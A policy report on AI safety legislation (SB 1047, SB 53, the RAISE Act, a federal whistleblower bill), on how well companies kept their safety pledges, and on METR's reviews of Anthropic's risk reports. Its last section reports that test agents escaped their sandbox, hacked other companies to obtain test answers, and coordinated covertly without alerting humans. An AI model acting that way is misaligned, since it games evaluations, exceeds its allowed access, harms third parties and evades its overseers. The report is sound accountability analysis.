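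None of the senators argued that company promises had made a law unnecessary. Blumenthal and Hawley still wanted to turn their 2023 framework into law, but a year after publishing it they had no bill text, and Blumenthal said he hoped to have it very soon. Congress was a long way from a binding rule on frontier models, and it is hard to see how the assurances could have prevented one. Klobuchar complained of a more ordinary obstacle, saying that two bills on AI in elections had passed their committee but that Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, had a problem with them.

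### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The witnesses agreed that people inside AI companies needed more legal protection. Saunders said employees did not know which part of the government to contact, and Mitchell described a potential whistleblower as one person against a rich company's lawyers. Toner explained that many worrying practices in AI were not illegal, so someone who reported them might have no protection. Some former OpenAI employees also supported California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed twelve days after the hearing.

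Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 because, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, restrictive agreements discourage current and former employees from approaching the government. The sponsors listed in U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) include Schatz, who led the first letter to Altman, and Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, who had questioned witnesses at the September hearing. Schatz evidently did not think OpenAI's reply had dealt with the problem.

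The bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. They could report it to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and double the lost pay. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

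In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the federal bill, compare it with California's SB 53. The state law protects people who report safety risks only if the danger is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a new model will often be unable to show that the harm would be so large. Gitau and colleagues warn that the federal bill could also leave some people unprotected, including specialist contractors who test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

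Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee in support of the bill, but in June 2026 the latest official action was still its referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. When the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated its list of selected federal AI bills on 3 August, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, had become law.

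## What part did assurances play in the defeat of California's SB 1047?

Congress never came close to voting on a binding rule for frontier models, but California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Some opponents had told him that companies were already cooperating on safety, and a few cited the White House pledges. But most of their arguments had nothing to do with trusting the companies, and Newsom did not mention any company promises when he explained his decision.

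### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. In August Wiener amended it heavily on advice from the industry, dropping the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the final version with nine votes against.

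The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order. The bill also covered versions made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation.

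The developer's duties concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity. The main duties were:

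1. before training, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, with only sensitive details removed;
2. before release, to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable;
3. every year from 2026, to hire an independent auditor, publish the report and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive;
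4. to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules and ask a court to order it to stop. Fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or put public safety at imminent risk. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a company that had spent $200 million on computing power could be fined up to $20 million the first time. The bill also protected employees who told the state about dangers.

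Wiener's bill would not have required developers to get permission to release a model. He pointed out that it was milder in this respect than the licensing system Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate the year before.

### Making the pledges binding

Wiener presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their word. In August 2024 he answered criticism from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told her that the bill's main aim was to make the largest companies carry out safety tests they had repeatedly promised. "The public should not have to rely on voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments," he wrote.

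Most of what SB 1047 would have required of companies was similar to voluntary pledges AI companies had made. The bill's requirements overlapped with the White House pledges on red-teaming and protecting model weights, and with the Seoul pledges on safety frameworks and withholding dangerous models.

The Seoul commitments let each company decide what level of risk was intolerable, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The pledges also had no equivalent of the bill's compulsory audits, its 72-hour deadline, or its requirement that data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A company could therefore intend to keep every pledge and still have honest objections to the bill.

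### The opponents' arguments

OpenAI, which had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring according to CalMatters (2024), came out against the bill on 21 August. Jason Kwon argued in a letter to Wiener that harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons are matters of national security (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that California would compete with those agencies for the few available specialists. He concluded that Washington should set the rules for frontier models, and that this would also help the United States stay ahead of China.

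A person could accept all of this without trusting OpenAI. But the argument also depends on the federal government acting, because leaving regulation to it would otherwise mean having no rules. As evidence that it was acting, Kwon cited the 2023 White House commitments, Biden's executive order and three bills in Congress. He said the bills would support the US AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education, and he did not suggest that any of them would require developers to test their models.

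Kwon also blurred the difference between a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's order, which he said included voluntary commitments that reinforced the company's "existing practices". Companies do not sign executive orders, and OpenAI made its pledges three months before Biden issued this one. A reader who did not know that could have thought the order already bound OpenAI to its promises.

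Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This criticism was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to state bodies enforcing rules on weapons risks. But he did not say which of the required tests or documents OpenAI would have found difficult.

Meta's objections were more specific and, like Google's, did not depend on a company's promise. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta policy executive Rob Sherman told Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required. He also called the bill's duties on companies that release open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, "unrealistic". Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make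 California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI, according to The Markup (2024).

Sherman's point about benchmarks also weakens the case for relying on pledges. If nobody yet knew how to test properly for dangerous abilities, Meta's own pledge to red-team its models gave the public little protection. In SIIA and CTA (2024), two trade groups requesting a veto went further, writing that the bill wrongly assumed that developers could assure the safety of their models and that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse. Yet the groups also praised leading firms for working closely with the US AI Safety Institute and called this a "sensible way" to make frontier models safer. The firms did that work by choice, so this part of the groups' argument depended on their continuing to cooperate.

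The broadest coalition wrote to Newsom on 6 September. California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including TechNet, an association to which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged, made four main objections to the text:

- Developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The coalition compared this to holding an engine designer responsible for every dangerous car that someone might build around the engine.
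- Cloud companies would have to collect intrusive information about their customers, and shutdown requirements would drive customers abroad.
- The definition of critical harm was so vague that it covered automated phishing, the use of fake messages to steal money or passwords.
- Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, because a cheap model can also do serious harm.

The coalition exaggerated the first and third objections. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, which is different from making them automatically liable. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using enough computing power and more than $10 million would have become the responsible developer instead. Phishing would have counted only if it caused harm on the scale of $500 million or mass casualties. But the worry about open models was real, because someone could remove a model's safeguards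 for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent the result.

The coalition also cited the pledges, telling Newsom that many of its members had supported the White House commitments and that it might support a California order or bill the following year. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) had similarly told Assembly members that companies had signed the pledges because they wanted a national approach. Both documents used the pledges as evidence that the industry was responsible and that Washington was handling the problem, but neither said whether the companies had kept them.

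Some Democrats in Congress probably did more to persuade Newsom, a fellow Democrat, than the companies did. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that standard tests for critical harm did not exist. She expected developers to stop releasing open models, and she thought companies might leave the state or withhold products there, as Meta had recently done with an advanced model in Europe. Wiener answered that moving would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, but this did not address the possibility that companies would withhold models.

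On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, told Newsom in a letter that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had not fixed the bill, and that Congress should deal with a matter of such national importance.

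Lofgren and Eshoo opposed the bill without arguing that companies could be trusted. They backed its public reporting rules and its protection for whistleblowers, for which they cited the Washington Post's report that OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from raising safety concerns. They also worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their own power. Campaign money is another possible explanation for their opposition, but it would be a different cause from believing a safety promise. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, notes that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital.

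| Argument against the bill | Who made it | Did it depend on trusting the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| National security is a federal responsibility | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo, trade groups | No |
| Federal efforts already deal with the problem | OpenAI, SIIA and CTA, California Chamber of Commerce | Partly, because the examples included pledges and voluntary cooperation |
| Testing science is immature | Meta, SIIA and CTA, House Democrats | No, and it makes pledges to test less reassuring |
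| Developers would stop releasing open models | Meta, California Chamber of Commerce, House Democrats | No |
| Companies would leave or withhold models | OpenAI, House Democrats | No, though it meant taking warnings about their plans seriously |
| Size and cost are poor measures of danger | California Chamber of Commerce | No |

### Anthropic and the former OpenAI employees

The strongest warning against relying on AI companies' statements came from one of those companies, Anthropic. On 21 August, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that some developers still had no safety protocol and that others had been vague about theirs. He also wrote that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or test results, and that lawmakers had no way to check whether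 companies were following their plans.

Anthropic had also helped to weaken the bill. In July it asked for extensive changes, above all to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and Wiener adopted many of them. Amodei argued that companies were better placed than most others to work out which safety practices were effective. He wanted the law to make them liable for bad results instead of telling them what to do. This approach relies on the companies' expertise, but it also assumes that they need a financial reason to use it well.

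The next day, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They told Newsom and legislative leaders that developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping their commitments and face consequences if they did not. Their examples of OpenAI falling short included its early release of GPT-4 in India and its exit agreements.

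They thought OpenAI's opposition raised doubts about how seriously it took its own promises. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can mean to keep a promise and still not want a state official to decide whether it has. OpenAI could have addressed those doubts by supporting the parts of the bill that matched its pledges and opposing the rest. In his letter, Kwon praised the bill's focus on safe development but proposed leaving the regulation of frontier models entirely to the federal government.

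### What Newsom wrote

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in his message to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024). He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it was not based on an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

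Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well need its own approach, especially if Congress did not act. He did not say that companies were already testing their models, or mention the White House or Seoul commitments.

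Newsom came closest to relying on voluntary arrangements when he mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, which he said was developing guidance on national security risks. The institute depended on companies to give it access to their models. But Newsom cited its experts' work, alongside risk studies by his own state agencies, and made no claim about how the companies were behaving.

SB 1047 easily meets the first three conditions of the four-step test. The companies had made identifiable pledges, opponents had described them to Newsom in writing, and a binding rule needed only his signature. There is almost no support for the fourth condition, that he would probably have signed the bill without those assurances. The public evidence suggests he had other reasons for the veto, but he may also have had private ones. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that industry insiders on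 both sides lobbied his office heavily during the month he had to decide, and records of those meetings might show that an executive's promise mattered.

The evidence points mostly to fear of harming the industry. Earlier that September, Newsom said the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", as MarTech's *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation* reported. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects and may have decided that a veto was safer after hearing so many industry voices call the bill dangerous. If Kousser is right, Newsom relied on the industry's word about what the law would do to companies, not about what companies were doing for safety.

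### Was the veto right on the merits?

Newsom's objection to the size threshold was a good one. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum. If a company had found a way to build an equally dangerous model for $20 million, the law would not have covered that model until the legislature amended the law.

But that objection is a reason to cover more models, and with the veto the law covered none. Newsom's second objection, that regulation should consider how people use a system, was weaker. That approach makes sense for an AI tool that screens job applicants, but less so for a general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the danger comes from what the model can do, and its developer may never know who is using it for that purpose.

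The best argument for the veto is probably that testing was immature. "Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, but courts usually apply it by asking what competent people in the field do, and in 2024 frontier developers had only a few years of practice and no settled tests. The bill directed courts to compare a company's protocol with those of similar developers, which would have helped. But waiting for the science also had a downside, because companies were releasing new models in the meantime. Wiener had told Lofgren that insisting on complete standards first would mean never passing a law.

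On the day of the veto, Wiener called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that both Congress and the Biden administration were "moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats. Less than four months later, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

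### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the companies' promises to test their models and have strong safety protocols. OpenAI was still urging Newsom to avoid separate state rules, and in August 2025 it compared such rules to regulations that might have slowed the development of transistors during the space race (OpenAI, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

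The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

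SB 53 makes some assurances legally enforceable. Suppose an executive tells legislators that the company checks whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company's framework says the same. In 2023, skipping the check would have broken only a pledge. Under SB 53, it would break the law because the company must follow its framework, and falsely claiming to have done the check could be a second violation. Legislators no longer have to depend on the company's goodwill, but someone still has to discover the breach, which is partly why the law protects whistleblowers. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an executive who was honestly wrong about a model's safety would not necessarily have violated it.

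SB 53's weakness is that each company writes its own framework. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that under a law that required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 penalizes companies that break their commitments but does little to ensure that those commitments are strong enough. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require independent audits or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its maximum fine is also much lower. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $10 million for a first serious violation, even for a model that barely met the cost threshold.

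Large companies found SB 53 easier to accept than SB 1047. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Their acceptance makes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 harder to explain. His decision to sign SB 53 supports his claim that he wanted binding rules and disliked the first bill's design. He would also have signed it if he approves AI laws only when the largest companies accept them. Under either explanation, he could have vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 without believing the companies' pledges.

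New York's RAISE Act works much the same way. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and bans false statements about them. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

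SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot repeal either law, but Congress could override both with a federal statute. The House draft of June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years.

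## How well have companies kept the pledges that governments accepted?

As far as public documents show, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have kept most of what they promised the White House in 2023, while the other ten signatories have kept well under half on average. By late 2025, eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not met the simplest one, which was to publish a safety framework. These findings depend on what companies choose to publish. An outside group that read unpublished evidence from Anthropic in 2026 came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

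### Turning eight pledges into a score

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a pledge, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own criteria. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledges' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each item. A company got one point if its own publications showed that it had done what the item described, and zero if they did not or if the researchers found nothing relevant. Only material that a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024 counted, so a leak or a newspaper investigation could not change a score. If an item concerned a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship model.

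Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item combinations, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the pledges caused many of the disagreements.

The first pledge, on red-teaming, became three items. Three companies' results show how the scores arose:

| Item | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
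| Tests by the company itself | 1: described tests for misuse, social harms and national security risks | 1: said its staff attacked its models by hand | 0: tested its image generator, but did not make clear for which risks |
| Tests by outside experts | 1: worked with biosecurity specialists | 0: no evidence | 0: worked with outside security researchers, but had no organised red-teaming programme |
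| Attention to all the dangers listed in the pledge | 1: described tests on national security, weapons, and trust and safety | 0: no evidence of tests for self-copying or the use of tools | 0: no evidence |
| Score | 100% | 33% | 0% |

Adobe scored zero even though it had tested its image generator before release. It might have earned the first point by publishing one more paragraph about how it tested the product.

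A stricter scorer might have withheld Anthropic's point on the third item, which would have lowered the company's total by about three percentage points. Amazon lost the point partly because it had not shown that it tested whether a model could copy itself. The reason given for Anthropic's point does not mention self-copying or tools, although Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic under another pledge with reporting tests of autonomous replication.

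### What the White House study found

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The differences between pledges were just as large:

| Pledge | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI content | 4 | 92% |
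| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two average scores for model weights, apparently because it counts Palantir as having no evidence in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

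Part of watermarking's lead comes from a scoring rule that automatically gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models, such as Anthropic. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, the best result for any pledge. Six of those eight helped run the industry body that sets a common standard for labelling content, so they already had a way to comply.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Describing in detail how a company guards its weights may help a thief, so a company that publishes nothing about its security could have good protection or none. The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse low scores, though, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security items. It is no excuse on the pledge to reward people who report flaws, since such a scheme attracts reports only if outsiders know about it. Half of the companies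 scored zero on that pledge.

Some of the vaguest promises were easy to meet. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it.

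The total also depends on how much each item counts. The 53% average treats all 30 items equally, so the pledge on public reports counts more than three times as much as the one on rewards. If each pledge counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google. Without watermarking, the average would be about 43%.

Several companies have described their own compliance more generously. Meta said it had met the pledge to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting, because they defined information sharing as giving other companies or governments more than the public could read. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but had not said whether they covered its AI systems. In 2024, six of the first seven signatories answered questions from MIT Technology Review, which found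 progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less progress on information sharing. Wang and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from more evidence.

A high score does not show that a pledge changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's business better. Their search also went back to the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so some points may reflect work that companies were already doing.

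### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company either has published one or has not. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met the commitment in full. This was a demanding test, since missing one part counted as failure, just as doing nothing did.

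*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) used a simpler test, which was whether each signatory had published a framework. By then 20 companies had signed, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. Outsiders can check this without inside information, and trade secrecy cannot explain the missing frameworks, because each company could decide what to put in its own.

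*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%.

Anthropic's scores of 80% on the White House pledges and 34% here are compatible, because the first measures a company against what it promised and the second against what a nuclear plant or an airline might have to do. The Seoul text did not require companies to match those industries, so a company could keep its promise to publish a framework even if an aviation regulator would reject that framework.

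The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed several practices from 2023, including safeguards for unreleased model weights, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta had thus promised twice to protect their weights. Seven months after Seoul, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that any of the four had done so.

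The public evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks consists mostly of individual disputes, such as the one over Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Broader indices rely on expert judgement. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven specialists graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and that Anthropic led in five. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the index found the industry as a whole failing to deal with "existential" threats. Such an index can cover conduct that a checklist misses, but seven other experts might give different grades.

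Companies can also change a promise instead of breaking it. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. One disputed example is the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about risk.

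Dario Amodei replied at length in October 2026. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological weapons, and accepted that the company had made some mistakes.

Flexibility has some merit, since a rule that a company wrote for its 2023 models may not suit its 2026 models. But if Calvin's description is right, the new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within its own limits. Anyone who scored Anthropic's conduct only against its latest framework would miss this problem.

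### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has. One part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument relied on a chain of claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if one misbehaved.

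Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models were not yet capable enough than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

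That last finding also affects the other assessments, because every score based on public documents is reliable only if those documents give a fair picture. Anthropic usually ranks first or second, but its public documents gave too favourable a picture of its monitoring. We can't tell from one company's report how common this is, and another company might have unpublished evidence that makes it look better.

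Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but could not check the evidence itself inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

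Reading the argument closely can still reveal a lot. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey, which was part of its case that its models could not yet automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from outside the report, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An official who relied only on the company's report would have reached the right conclusion from evidence that did not support it.

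Access widened that autumn. On 15 October, according to the Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team and would have no veto over their risk analysis. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

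METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions, so they had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

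Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

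METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not made METR deferential. But they do not answer the objection about authority, because METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion and the company can still ignore it or decline to invite METR back.

### Which promises companies kept, and when officials could have known

Companies were best at keeping promises that helped their business or required little of them. All 16 White House signatories joined a government-run consortium on AI safety and published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Companies did worse when a promise meant giving up something valuable, such as confidential information or, in OpenAI's case, a share of its computing power. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared unpublished information with the government.

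In 2023 officials had no record of compliance to consult, but they could see from the pledges' text that some had no test for success. They could also have asked each company what it was already doing, so they could measure later progress. Wang and colleagues used only documents that were public by the end of 2024, and a few civil servants could have done much of the same work by September 2024, when Governor Newsom was considering SB 1047. They would have found many published reports but little information about security.

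By the autumn of 2026, officials could read the scores, the count of missing frameworks and METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence. But they could not learn from public documents how well Meta, which scored zero on protecting its model weights, was guarding them, because that would have required an inspection inside the company.

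## What did US lawmakers say and do after the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Over the next four months members of both parties questioned the company, and several proposed binding rules, but Congress passed none. Some lawmakers accused OpenAI of withholding details of the break-in, but none seems to have said publicly that executives' earlier assurances had misled Congress.

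### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had been hacked and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had lowered their safeguards for the test. According to the company's account, summarised in a letter to Sam Altman from 29 House Democrats (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face because it might have held the answers to the test. METR, which examined part of the evidence, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. The agents also hacked Modal Labs, an AI infrastructure firm in New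 York.

Later reports revealed a much larger operation than OpenAI had first described. According to a September summary of those reports by Casar, a Texas Democrat, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, about 700 joined the attack, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the tests continue both times.

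Altman had assured the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before releasing them. These agents did their damage during testing, so the break-in exposed a danger that his assurance had not covered.

### Altman's visit and the August letter

Altman met several senators in Washington on 29 July, including Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reports that he discussed the hack "a little bit", but the meetings mainly concerned OpenAI's next models. He was also due to see Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). As with Altman's private meetings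 in 2023, the public does not know whether he made any promises.

Two days later, senior Democrats and Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee asked him for a briefing. In their letter, they expressed concern that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

On 10 August, the 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, asking it to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions within two weeks. In one question, they came close to accusing the company of breaking its word. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to develop robust tests for long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks, but admitted nearly a year later, in February 2026, that it still lacked them. According to the letter, OpenAI released a model that same month that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity. Its safety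 framework called for extra safeguards against misalignment, but the company left them out on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If this account is right, OpenAI skipped the safeguards because it judged that the model lacked an ability the company could not reliably measure.

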